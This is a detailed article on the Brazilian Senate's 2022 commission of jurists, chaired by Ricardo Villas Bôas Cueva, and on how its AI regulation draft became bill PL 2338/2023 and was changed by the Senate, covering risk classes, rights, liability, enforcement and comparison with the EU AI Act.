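# Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and the Brazilian jurists' draft of AI regulation

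## Cueva and the Senate's commission of jurists

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva is a justice of Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the country's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. In 2022 he chaired a commission of eighteen legal experts who drafted a law on artificial intelligence for the Federal Senate. In 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, used the draft as the basis of a bill (*projeto de lei*), PL 2338/2023. The Senate passed a rewritten version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

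Cueva was an attorney for the federal treasury and a member of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, before he joined the STJ in 2011.

### The three earlier bills

When Pacheco set up the commission, the Senate already had three short AI bills before it. Senator Eduardo Gomes was their rapporteur, the member who writes the report on a bill and proposes the text for the vote. Gomes (2024) later summarised each bill article by article in *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*.

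PL 5051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, had seven articles. Its most specific rule was that AI systems may only assist human decisions, with whoever supervises the system liable for damage. PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, had six articles. Most set out foundations, objectives and guidelines for government, and one listed obligations for AI products. Senators proposed seventeen amendments to this second bill. In one, Valentim tried to add his rule about human decisions, and another senator wanted to add a definition of AI.

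PL 21/2020, by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, carried more weight because the Chamber had already passed it. Its ten articles defined AI, set out an objective, foundations and principles, and gave guidelines to public authorities. Under Article 8, existing sectoral bodies would write the detailed rules for their own fields. Liability depended mainly on fault, so a person harmed by an AI system would usually have to show that somebody had acted wrongly.

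Because the Chamber had passed PL 21/2020 first, any Senate rewrite would have gone back to the deputies for a final decision. Under Article 65 of the constitution, a bill that one house passes goes to the other for review. If the second house approves it unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. If the second house rejects it, the bill dies. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the first house, which can accept or reject the amendments but cannot write new ones.

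Most of the detailed argument over PL 21/2020 comes from hearings that the commission held in April and May 2022, which Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) summarizes at length, with quotations. Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the Recife research institute IP.rec, objected that the bill attached no consequence or sanction to its provisions. Paulo Rená, of the internet research institute IRIS, found no method of oversight in it, such as a duty to assess a system's impact. Luca Belli, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio, said the choice was between a useless law and one that people can translate into specific, intelligible obligations. Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records a similar but more practical complaint from Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, that principles can guide a judge very well but are not always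 as good at guiding companies and developers.

The bill's light approach had defenders. Ana Paula Bialer, a lawyer in private practice, wanted a framework limited to principles and advised against a detailed list of rights. Caitlin Mulholland, of the Catholic university PUC-Rio, thought it was too early to go beyond principles while the debate was still immature. Virgílio Almeida, of the Federal University of Minas Gerais, made probably the most serious argument on this side, which was that path dependence could make it harder to respond to later technologies if a law were written now. He was not defending PL 21/2020 as such, and he also warned the commission about surveillance, discrimination and the loss of autonomy.

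The jurists wrote in their final report that most speakers wanted concrete rules. Of the roughly sixty people who spoke, the footnotes to that sentence list twelve who wanted such rules and four who preferred to keep the law general. That is a clear majority of those who addressed the point, but less support than "most speakers" suggests.

### Mandate, members and rules

Pacheco created the commission by Act No. 4 of 17 February 2022. According to the official record (Senado Federal, 2022), its mandate was to help prepare a substitute text that would replace the full wording of the three pending bills. Only senators and deputies could turn the jurists' proposal into law.

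Besides Cueva and Mendes, the members were Georges Abboud, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Estela Aranha, Bruno Bioni, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, Danilo Doneda, Ana Frazão, Clara Iglesias Keller, Juliano Maranhão, Claudia Lima Marques, Filipe Medon, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Wederson Advincula Siqueira, Thiago Sombra, Mariana Valente and Miriam Wimmer. The commission had strong expertise in data protection. Doneda had helped to write Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, and Wimmer represented the authority that enforces it.

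Senado Federal's *Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas*, which the members adopted at their first meeting, sets out the duties of the chair and the rapporteur. As chair, Cueva drew up the work plan, ran the meetings, had the final decision on which experts to invite and held the casting vote in a tie. As rapporteur, Mendes gathered the contributions, could merge competing suggestions for the same provision, and presented the report with the draft text. Members decided by simple majority, and those who disagreed could ask to have their dissent recorded in the minutes.

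That first meeting took place on 30 March 2022. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva told the members that Brazil had already got past its hesitation over whether to regulate AI, and that one of the hard choices ahead was how far to go beyond principles. Frazão expected the members to agree on goals but disagree on how to reach them. Doneda was more cautious. He said that Brazil's good record with its internet law of 2014 and the LGPD made it tempting to treat AI as the next in the series, but that lawmakers had worked with settled concepts in those cases and had none for AI.

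The members gave themselves 120 days. Their timetable had them finishing on 12 August.

### The hearings

The commission held public hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May, in twelve panels on subjects ranging from the definition of AI to civil liability and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). In their final report, the jurists gave totals of more than fifty speakers and more than thirty hours, while Mendes, summing up on 18 May, gave about sixty guests and more than twenty hours. Her figures seem more accurate, because the panel lists add up to sixty names, and twelve panels at the hour and three-quarters that the chair allotted to each on 29 April would take twenty-one hours.

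The commission accepted written submissions until 10 June and received 102, from companies, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and individuals. On 9 and 10 June it also held an international seminar with seven panels and more than twenty speakers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Irina Orssich, who led AI policy at the European Commission. Several guests warned the Brazilians against simply transplanting foreign rules. The Senate's legislative consultants added a study of more than 600 pages on AI regulators in 31 OECD countries.

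One of the most disputed questions at the hearings was who should enforce the law. Ivar Hartmann, of the São Paulo business school Insper, wanted an independent agency specifically for AI and did not think scattered regulators could do the job. Fernando Filgueiras, a political scientist at the Federal University of Goiás, found it hard to imagine any single body doing it and proposed that existing agencies share the work under common criteria set by law. Crisleine Yamaji, of the banking federation Febraban, feared that banks would answer to two supervisors for the same system. Almeida doubted that a new agency could hire qualified staff, given the strong market demand for them.

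Saraiva had criticised PL 21/2020 for having no sanctions, but he also thought a new authority unnecessary. P&D Brasil, an industry association, by contrast asked for the law to settle the question and was open to a central body. Its legal adviser, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, argued in Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) that such a body could set the basic rules and coordinate the sectoral ones. Even supporters of sectoral regulation conceded that somebody had to keep the sectoral rules from contradicting one another.

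Camargo's larger concern was that regulation should be proportionate to risk. Using another speaker's example from the day before, he said that a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm poses a very different risk from a driverless car on a city street, although the technology may be much the same. He argued that if the law put heavy duties on both, Brazilian factories and farms would give up useful, low-risk systems. He wanted the duties and liability for each system to depend on its specific purpose.

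Some speakers questioned the timing of a law, and a few questioned the need for one. Sergio Paulo Gallindo, head of the technology industry association Brasscom, accepted that regulation was necessary but wanted it to be "surgical" and to wait until the technology had matured. He said advanced countries legislate late to encourage innovation. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, told the commission she did not know whether Brazil needed an AI bill. Andriei Gutierrez, who spoke for the digital business association camara-e.net on the following panel, answered her that he wanted a law because companies, citizens and the state all needed legal certainty.

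Mendes's summary of 18 May reported less disagreement. She described a broad consensus on the need for regulation and on its timing, but she drew on the first day's panels, while Gallindo, Guedes and others with doubts had spoken on later days. On liability, she said the specialists firmly criticised the fault-based rule in PL 21/2020 but were divided over whether AI needed its own liability regime or existing law was enough. One model raised was a European Parliament proposal that combined strict liability for high-risk systems, where the victim need not prove fault, with a presumption of fault for other systems. The commission's draft later made a similar distinction.

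### Criticism of the membership

On 23 February 2022, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of 51 digital-rights and academic organisations, objected to the list of members in an open letter to Pacheco, Cueva and Gomes. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the coalition welcomed the commission but pointed out that it had no Black or indigenous jurist, and that its make-up took no account of Brazil's regions or of the interests that AI systems affect. The coalition also thought a panel of lawyers was too narrow, because opaque algorithms, discrimination and the grading of risks called for computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists as well.

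The groups asked Pacheco to appoint more members. They also asked the commission to hold hearings with gender and racial parity and to set up thematic groups that included specialists from other fields.

The hearings partly met the second request. The commission's rules required members to consider racial and gender diversity and a spread of sectors when they suggested speakers, and the work plan added regional variety. The guests included professors from the federal universities of Amazonas and Alagoas and the computer scientist Nina da Hora. A panel on bias and discrimination included Tarcízio Silva, who spoke about algorithmic racism, and Sílvio Almeida of the Instituto Luiz Gama. But two speakers the chair announced on 29 April are not on that day's list of participants: Mariah Rafaela Silva, a researcher with O Panóptico, a project that monitors facial recognition, and Joamila Brito,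 a data scientist from PretaLab, a network of Black women in technology.

Members defended the process when they handed over their work in December. Medon, in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), considered its great virtue to be that the jurists had talked less and listened more to society. Alves thought the consultation might give their text greater legitimacy than the Chamber's bill. The consultation is a fair reply to the charge that the commission heard only lawyers, but it does not answer the complaint about who wrote the draft. Guests on 29 April had fifteen minutes each and no vote, members of the commission coordinated the drafting groups, and the rules of March 2022 and the final report list the same eighteen names. Two years later, Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) repeated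 the objection about race, region and affected interests.

### Drafting and delivery

After the hearings the members split into five groups, coordinated by Keller (concepts and principles), Wimmer (rights and governance), Bioni (risk categories and impact assessment), Valente (measures for innovation) and Doneda (supervision and enforcement). The commission had an August deadline, but on 14 July Pacheco gave it another 120 days.

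Much of the negotiation took place in private. The final report lists thirteen internal meetings between June and December, but only one public working meeting, on 20 October, between the seminar and the vote. Cueva said at the end that the members had voiced their opinions intensely in the internal meetings and very little in the public ones. The published transcripts therefore show what the guests disagreed about, but little of what divided the jurists or which of them gave way.

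On 1 December 2022 Mendes presented the report by video link, and the commission approved it unanimously. Cueva said that day that the text reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions the commission had collected (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT the day before, more than six months after the hearings ended, so no speaker had been able to take it into account.

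Doneda was too ill to attend the vote. He died on 4 December, according to IDP's *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, and his colleagues dedicated the report to him. They delivered it to Pacheco on 6 December. It ran to more than 900 pages and included the draft law, which had a little over forty articles. Cueva said he hoped they had not erred by doing too much or too little.

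Two days later the Senate closed the commission and ordered the report attached to the three old bills. In 2023 Pacheco instead introduced a new bill based on the draft. Because that bill began in the Senate, any changes the Chamber makes to it must go back to the Senate.

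## What the 2022 draft would have required

When Mendes presented the draft on 1 December 2022, she described three pillars: rights for people affected by AI systems, a grading of systems by risk, and duties for those who build or use them (Senado Federal, *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Pacheco kept all three in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The first 34 articles of his bill have the same numbering as the jurists' text and differ from it only in minor wording.

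The duties fall on suppliers and operators (Article 4). A supplier develops an AI system, or has one developed, to sell it or to use it in a service under its own name. An operator uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Some foreign texts call the operator the "user", but Mendes said Brazilians would take that word to mean the consumer. One firm can be both supplier and operator.

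The commission limited its draft to the relations between these parties and the people their systems affect. Maranhão pointed out at the same meeting that the commission had left AI's effects on jobs and the environment to other policies.

### Sorting systems by risk

Before a supplier puts any AI system on the market or into service, it must assess the system's degree of risk (Article 13). Mendes thought this would be quite simple, because the supplier only has to check whether the system's purpose is on the draft's list of high-risk uses. If the purpose is not listed, the supplier still keeps a record of the assessment so that it can account for it later.

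The weakness of self-grading is that the supplier has the most to gain from a low grade. As a check, the supervisory authority can reclassify a system after giving notice, and can order an impact assessment while it investigates. If it finds that the risk is high, all the high-risk duties apply, and the supplier may also face penalties for a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment. But suppliers and operators have to notify the authority only of systems they have graded as high-risk (Article 22), so it would learn of the others only through a complaint, an incident or its own inquiries.

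Article 14 forbids three uses outright, as excessive risk:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or people with disabilities, to the same end;
- social scoring by public authorities, meaning a universal score for behaviour or personality that governs access to goods, services and public policies, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate.

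Article 15 separately restricts live biometric identification by the police. The first two bans are loosely worded, since both also cover behaviour "against the foundations of this law", and Article 2 lists ten such foundations, from human rights to free enterprise. Article 16 oddly requires the authority to regulate excessive-risk systems, although Article 14 forbids them.

The high-risk list in Article 17 has fourteen entries. They cover critical infrastructure, education, hiring and the management of workers, access to essential services, credit, emergency dispatch, the courts, autonomous vehicles, health care, biometric identification, migration and border control, and three kinds of criminal or administrative investigation. Some entries are broad. "Applications in the area of health", for example, could include a good deal of harmless software. The entry on autonomous vehicles is narrower.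 It applies only where their use can put people at physical risk, which would probably exclude the driverless seeding machine that Camargo had described at the hearings.

Mendes said that the list was not merely illustrative, because the jurists wanted firms to know for certain what counted as high risk. But Article 18 lets the authority add new uses to both the high-risk and forbidden lists if they meet at least one of nine criteria. One criterion is that a system may negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service, which is true of many systems. The main restraint on the authority is that it must first consult the sector's regulator and the public, hold a hearing and analyse the regulatory impact.

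A later rewrite of the draft kept the power to reclassify systems. Peck, in *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, told a Senate hearing on the rewritten text that this power made long-term investment in AI uncertain. The data-policy think tank CIPL (2024) supported risk-based duties but preferred a rebuttable presumption to fixed lists, so that a firm could show that its system was less dangerous than its category implied.

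### The rights of affected people

Article 5 lists six rights, and the articles after it set the conditions for each. The right to human participation has two levels.

| Right | Article | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Information before use | 7 | Whenever a system affects a person |
| Explanation of a result | 8 | Whenever a system affects a person, on request |
| Freedom from discrimination | 12 | Whenever a system affects a person |
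| Privacy and data protection | 5 | Whenever a system affects a person, under existing law |
| Contesting a result | 9 | Relevant legal effects, or a significant impact on the person's interests |
| Human intervention or review | 10 | Relevant legal effects, or a significant impact, unless review is provably impossible |
| Final decision by a human | 11 | Effects that are hard or impossible to reverse, or danger to life or physical integrity |

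These rights apply regardless of risk class. A supplier that has correctly graded its system as low-risk must still explain its results, and anyone significantly affected by a result can contest it and ask for human review. The draft does not define "significant", so the authority and the courts would have had to decide which effects qualify.

The draft requires that people be told in advance that the interaction or decision is automated, what the system does and how it affects them, who operates it, what role humans play, which categories of personal data it uses, and what the operator has done about security, accuracy and discrimination. Any explanation must be free, in understandable language, and provided within fifteen days, or thirty in complex cases. It must cover both the general logic of the system and the main factors behind the particular result.

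In *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) identified several points of contact between the draft and the LGPD. The LGPD already lets people ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be human. The draft would have required a human reviewer, and it also covered partly automated decisions.

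Article 12, on the right to non-discrimination, also bans systems that may lead to discrimination, including indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a particular group at a disadvantage. Operators may treat people differently if they can show a reasonable and legitimate justification. The jurists took their definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. The Senado Federal described racism as central among Brazil's structural inequalities in the statement of reasons for the draft.

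### Duties of suppliers and operators

The draft would have required every supplier and operator to have internal governance measures, whatever the system's risk (Article 19). They would have had to be open about their use of AI, manage data to prevent discriminatory bias, comply with data protection law, properly separate training, test and validation data, and secure the system. These measures would have applied from the first design until the system was retired.

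For high-risk systems, Article 20 adds:

- documentation of how the system works and of the decisions made in building it;
- automatic logs of its operation;
- tests of accuracy and robustness suited to the sector;
- further measures against bias, including an inclusive development team;
- technical measures that make results explainable.

The people who supervise such a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, override its output and shut it down. Article 21 also requires public bodies to consult the public before they use a high-risk system, to log who used it and for what purpose, and to stop using it if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks. The members had debated a whole chapter on the public sector before they settled on this article.

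The heaviest duty is the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of a high-risk system's dangers and the measures against them (Articles 22 to 26). Functionally independent professionals with technical, scientific and legal knowledge must carry it out, and the authority decides when they have to come from outside the supplier. The four steps are preparation, understanding the risk, mitigation and monitoring. The assessors record known and foreseeable risks, the system's benefits, the likelihood and severity of harms, the number of people those harms could affect, test results, and any risk that remains after mitigation. Where harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

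Firms have to publish the assessment's conclusions, though not their trade secrets, and keep the assessment up to date throughout the system's life. Article 43 of the bill as introduced provides for a public database of these documents. The rules on participation are inconsistent. Every update must include some consultation of interested parties (Article 25), but the authority can choose whether to require the participation of affected groups in the first assessment (Article 24), when outsiders could most easily influence the design.

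Article 22 also places the duty on both suppliers and operators without dividing the work between them. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system would not know whether it could rely on the vendor's assessment or had to produce its own. Senator Laércio Oliveira raised this point against a later version of the bill, and his *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)* proposed putting the duty on suppliers and developers alone.

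If a firm discovers an unexpected risk to people's rights after launch, it must immediately tell the authority and the people affected (Article 24). Article 31 requires firms to report serious security incidents within a "reasonable" period that the authority sets. These incidents include danger to life, the interruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The authority can order firms to reverse or limit the effects.

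### Liability and enforcement

Article 27 would have required a supplier or operator to compensate in full for any damage its system caused, however autonomous the system was. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability would have been strict, with each party liable in proportion to its part in the damage. For all other systems, the supplier or operator would have been presumed at fault unless it proved otherwise. PL 21/2020 had mostly left it to the victim to prove fault.

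Under Article 28, a supplier or operator escapes liability by proving that it did not circulate, use or profit from the system, or that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event.

Article 29 leaves the consumer code in force, and Mendes noted that liability under the code is already strict and joint. This narrows the practical difference between the draft's two regimes. A shopper harmed by a low-risk system could still rely on strict liability, so the presumption of fault would matter mainly outside consumer relations, for example between two companies. The consumer group Idec (2024), commenting on a later text, wanted strict and joint liability for every AI system.

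Speakers at the hearings had disagreed over whether one agency or many regulators should supervise AI, and the jurists proposed a compromise. The federal executive would designate a central authority (Articles 32 and 33), which would coordinate with the existing sectoral regulators through a permanent forum (Article 34). Mendes argued that a central body was needed to receive the impact assessments, update the list of high-risk uses and monitor compliance. But the draft does not name the body, and it does not require the executive to create a new one or make it independent.

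Under Article 36 of the bill as introduced, the authority can issue a warning, impose a fine, publicise the violation, bar a firm from sandboxes for up to five years, suspend a system, or forbid the processing of particular databases. For excessive-risk systems, the authority must at least impose a fine and, if the violator is a company, also suspend "its activities" in part or in full. Read literally, "its activities" could mean the business itself and not just the forbidden system.

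A private company can be fined at most 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, net of taxes, and no fine may exceed R$50 million per violation. Inside Privacy's *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* gives the same two figures for the 2022 draft but joins them with "or". Under the bill's wording, both limits apply and the lower one sets the maximum. The R$50 million cap is the lower limit for companies with revenue above R$2.5 billion, so a company with R$4 billion faces a maximum of R$50 million instead of R$80 million. Above that threshold, the maximum fine is a smaller share of revenue as revenue grows. A company that commits several violations can face several fines.

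Firms could also apply for a regulatory sandbox (Articles 38 to 41 of the bill as introduced). They would have to present an innovative project, explain its expected benefits and plan for how it would end. They would remain liable for any harm to third parties during the trial. These articles do not specify which duties the authority may relax, or for how long, so a firm could not tell from the bill alone what it would gain by applying. The same part of the bill has a copyright exception for text and data mining.

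### A refused loan

Suppose a bank builds its own AI system to decide on personal loans. The bank is then both supplier and operator. Its preliminary assessment is short, because Article 17 lists systems that assess a natural person's ability to take on debt or establish their credit rating. The system is high-risk. (A system that scored only companies would not fall under this entry.)

Before launch, the bank would have to prepare the technical documentation, test the system, check its data for bias, and set up logs and human supervision. It would also have to complete an impact assessment, send it to the authority with the preliminary assessment, and publish the conclusions. The Central Bank would continue to regulate the bank. Article 34 obliges the two authorities to coordinate, but the bank would still answer to both, as Yamaji had feared on behalf of the banks.

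A bank would first have to tell a loan applicant that the decision is automated, what data the system uses and what part humans play. If the bank refused her, she could ask for an explanation and would receive it within fifteen days. Suppose the main factors were an old debt and her postcode. If she had already paid the debt, she could have the record corrected under Article 9. She could also contest the result and ask for human review, since a refused loan very likely counts as a significant impact. According to Senado Federal, Bioni used credit as an example of the decisions the draft was meant for. She could not normally insist that a human make the final decision, because a bank can reverse a refusal.

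The postcode is a harder case because it looks neutral but, in a segregated city, may stand in for race or class. Article 12 covers that kind of indirect discrimination. The bank would presumably reply that postcodes help predict default, and the dispute would then be about whether that is a reasonable and legitimate justification. The draft does not specify how much predictive value is enough. The explanation she receives would help her make the argument, but evidence about other applicants would help more. An individual explanation does not provide that evidence, though the published impact assessment might if its conclusions are detailed enough.

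If the bank did not resolve her complaint in time, she could petition the authority (Article 32). She could also go to court, alone or as part of a collective action (Article 6). She would not have to prove fault there, but she would need to show a loss and connect it to the system. Any fine would be separate from her compensation. The draft gives her a right to a fair review but not to credit, so the human reviewer could reconsider everything and still refuse the loan.

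### The European model

The jurists borrowed a good deal from the AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, which the EU was still negotiating when they wrote. All three of the draft's outright bans have a counterpart in the European text, as do twelve of the fourteen high-risk uses. The exceptions are autonomous vehicles and health care, which the EU handled mainly through its product safety laws. The closest match is in human oversight, where Article 20 lists the five abilities required of supervisors in the same order and nearly the same words as the European text. The database, the reports of serious incidents and the sandboxes are also modeled on the European proposal.

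Palhares and Villela (2023) noted in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* that the jurists relied on recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as well as European sources. The draft's definition of AI partly matches the OECD's.

The largest difference from the Commission's proposal is the chapter on rights. The Brazilian jurists put the rights to an explanation and to contest a result near the front of their text and applied them to every AI system. The Commission's proposal was close to product safety law. It set duties for those who make and use AI systems but gave the people affected neither of these rights, so they had to rely on other laws, chiefly the EU's data protection regulation.

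The other main difference is liability, which the European proposal did not cover. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive under which victims would generally still have to show fault, although courts could sometimes presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Brazilian draft included liability rules in the same law, and they favoured victims more than the directive did.

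The EU text would also have required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment against technical requirements before sale, which the provider would usually have done itself. Brazil's equivalent was the impact assessment with its published conclusions. The Brazilian authority would have had more freedom to extend the lists, since the European Commission could add high-risk uses only within eight fixed areas and could not add bans. The EU's maximum fine for the worst violations was €30 million or 6% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, compared with R$50 million (about €9 million) in Brazil.

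The resemblance made it easy to object that the jurists had copied Europe. Anticipating this, they denied in their statement of reasons that the draft was a legal transplant, and pointed to its treatment of discrimination and vulnerable groups as a response to Brazilian conditions. This is a good defence of the chapters on rights and liability, but a much weaker one of the risk classes and oversight duties, where the jurists plainly worked from the European text.

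A related objection is that rules of this kind are too heavy for small firms. A start-up with a single high-risk product would need an impact assessment by independent experts, logs, tests, documentation and continual updates, much like a large bank. The jurists argued more generally that protecting rights and encouraging innovation do not conflict, because clear rules give firms legal certainty. Article 32 also allows the authority to set different conditions and requirements for small firms and start-ups, and Article 36 of the bill as introduced requires it to consider a violator's economic condition when setting a sanction.

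But Article 32 only permits such relief, and a small firm could not know in advance whether it would get any. The European proposal made an exception for credit-scoring systems that small providers put into service for their own use. Article 17 does not, so a small Brazilian lender with its own scoring system would start with the same duties as the largest bank in the country.

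## How Congress changed the draft

Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, when the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill No. 2338 of 2023 regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence* begins. On 15 August the Senate created a temporary committee, the CTIA, to examine the jurists' report and the bills on AI. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it, and Gomes was again the rapporteur.

According to Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, the CTIA had held twelve hearings by July 2024 and held another in September. Two of the jurists, Aranha (by then an adviser at the Ministry of Justice) and Maranhão, returned as witnesses.

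Gomes released a preliminary text on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) covered only a few points because the Rio technology institute had little time to comment. Revisions continued until December. The Senate's record of Pacheco's bill lists reports by Gomes on 7 and 18 June and revised texts on 4 July, 28 November and 3 December. The committee postponed a vote in July after Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay. The news outlet Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and resistance from the right, for a failed attempt to vote.

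The CTIA approved the bill on 5 December 2024, after senators filed 198 amendments. Five days later the full Senate passed it by symbolic vote, without counting individual votes. Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta had their opposition recorded. The same vote shelved the older bills, including PL 21/2020. The Senate sent its text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

### What the Senate kept and what it weakened

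The Senate kept the jurists' basic design of rights, risk classes and duties that grow with risk. It changed much of what was inside.

| Matter | As introduced in 2023 | As passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before launch | Mandatory for every system | Good practice for most systems |
| High-risk list | Meant to be definite, though the authority could add to it | Openly illustrative |
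| Explanation, contesting a result, human review | Available whatever the risk class | For people affected by high-risk systems |
| Liability | Strict for high risk, presumed fault for the rest | Existing consumer and civil law |
| Parties with duties | Supplier and operator | Developer, distributor and deployer |
| Supervision | One authority, which the executive would name | A network under the data protection authority |
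| Maximum fine | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation | The same |

Gomes made the preliminary assessment optional to respect and encourage economic freedom, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). A high-risk system carries the same duties whether or not anyone has assessed it, but a firm that skips the assessment may not realize its system is high-risk and will have no record to show the authority later. Gomes also removed impact assessment requirements that he considered excessive.

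The Senate tied the strongest rights to the high-risk class. Under Article 5, anyone affected by an AI system still has the right to be told about it, as well as the rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review moved to Article 6, which covers high-risk systems. To use those rights, a person treated badly by a system not listed as high-risk would first have to argue that it is.

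Gomes disagreed with industry about the high-risk list. He wanted it open to additions, so that firms with dangerous but unlisted uses would not gain an unfair advantage over competitors whose uses were listed. In return, regulators have to give fuller reasons when they add a use.

Pacheco's bill as introduced defined discrimination by a list of personal characteristics that included race, gender and social class. In a less visible change, Gomes dropped the list from the text of 3 December 2024 and counted a neutral-looking criterion as indirect discrimination only if it was "abusive or unlawful". A borrower who suspects that her postcode counted against her would probably have to show what was wrong with using it, whereas the earlier wording would have required the bank to justify it.

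The Senate also dropped the jurists' two liability regimes. Consumers keep the strict liability of the consumer code, and other victims rely on the civil code, where they normally have to prove fault unless the activity is inherently risky. Judges should consider the system's autonomy and risk, and they must shift the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when how the system works makes proof excessively hard. These rules are better for victims than those in PL 21/2020, but a company harmed by another company's system loses the automatic presumption of fault that the jurists proposed.

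The Senate was stricter than the jurists in a few places. It banned AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material, systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to predict crime, and autonomous weapons. The jurists had listed crime prediction as high-risk and left the other two out. The weapons ban has a large gap because Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. It also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, and provides for simpler rules for open standards and public-interest projects.

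### Workers and information integrity

The jurists had left AI's effects on jobs to other policies. The Senate added guidelines for public authorities on protecting work and workers, including support for continuous training. SEESP, the engineers' union of São Paulo state, said the text of 28 November was an improvement in labour rights. A week later, Gomes called the guarantees minimal and said the executive branch should develop the debate.

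He rejected amendments from both sides. Rogério wanted to delete the guidelines, which he considered bureaucratic. Senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho wanted to guarantee human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties. Costa pointed to app workers who already lose their accounts without knowing why. The high-risk list covers systems for managing workers, so many app workers could probably ask for review under Article 6, but Costa's amendment would have made this certain.

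The dispute over "information integrity" lasted until the final days. Gomes used the term for an environment where people can get reliable, diverse and accurate information. On 3 December he removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list, as three senators had asked. But he kept threats to information integrity and the democratic process among the grounds on which regulators could add new high-risk uses, arguing that the concept of information integrity was already established at the United Nations and the G20.

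Two days later, Gomes also deleted the criterion, along with an article that had required generative AI developers to consider risks to information integrity. He accepted Rogério's proposal for a new Article 77, meant to prevent the law from restricting free expression. Rogério had proposed that only a specific law could regulate the circulation of online content, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend it. Gomes explained that his text must never be used against freedom of expression.

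Costa thought the disagreement was artificial. He argued that the bill dealt with those who build AI systems, not with people who spread falsehoods, and that somebody who pays for an AI-written article should get accurate information. Information integrity remains a principle of the bill, and firms must still report serious violations of it as incidents. But the high-risk list no longer includes social networks' recommendation systems, which reach far more Brazilians than most systems on the list.

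### The supervisory system

The 2022 draft left the executive to choose the central authority. The Senate created a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) and, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported, put it under the data protection authority, the ANPD. Sectoral regulators keep control of their own fields, so the Central Bank would write the AI rules for banks. The ANPD coordinates these regulators but is not their superior, and it regulates directly only where a sector has no regulator.

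Congresso em Foco reported that Gomes preferred this decentralised arrangement because a single agency would create more bureaucracy. The arrangement addresses the banks' fear of two supervisors better than the jurists' text did. It is less clear what happens when regulators disagree, because the coordinator cannot give the others orders. Gomes refused to add seats for business confederations, arguing that the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent interest groups.

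### Industry and digital-rights groups

Just before the committee vote, Brasil de Fato still counted CNI, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. On 5 December Gomes thanked CNI for indicating that it broadly agreed with the text, though with recommendations. He also thanked the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the health confederation CNSaúde, broadcasters, artists and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, but not the large platforms.

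Industry's change of tone is not surprising, since it had won an optional preliminary assessment, lighter impact assessments and the end of the special liability rules. But Gomes rejected amendments that would have limited the duties for general-purpose AI to high-risk systems. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, later studied the Senate's text and still stressed the need for clear rules that encourage innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights.

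The digital-rights groups had more reason to be disappointed. Coalizão Direitos na Rede had argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that developers must build in transparency and diversity from the design stage, or AI would entrench structural discrimination. Idec saw real advances in the April 2024 text, but also a series of problems. The coalition still backed the December text, which suggests that it preferred a weakened law to none, or to something closer to PL 21/2020.

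### Facial recognition in public places

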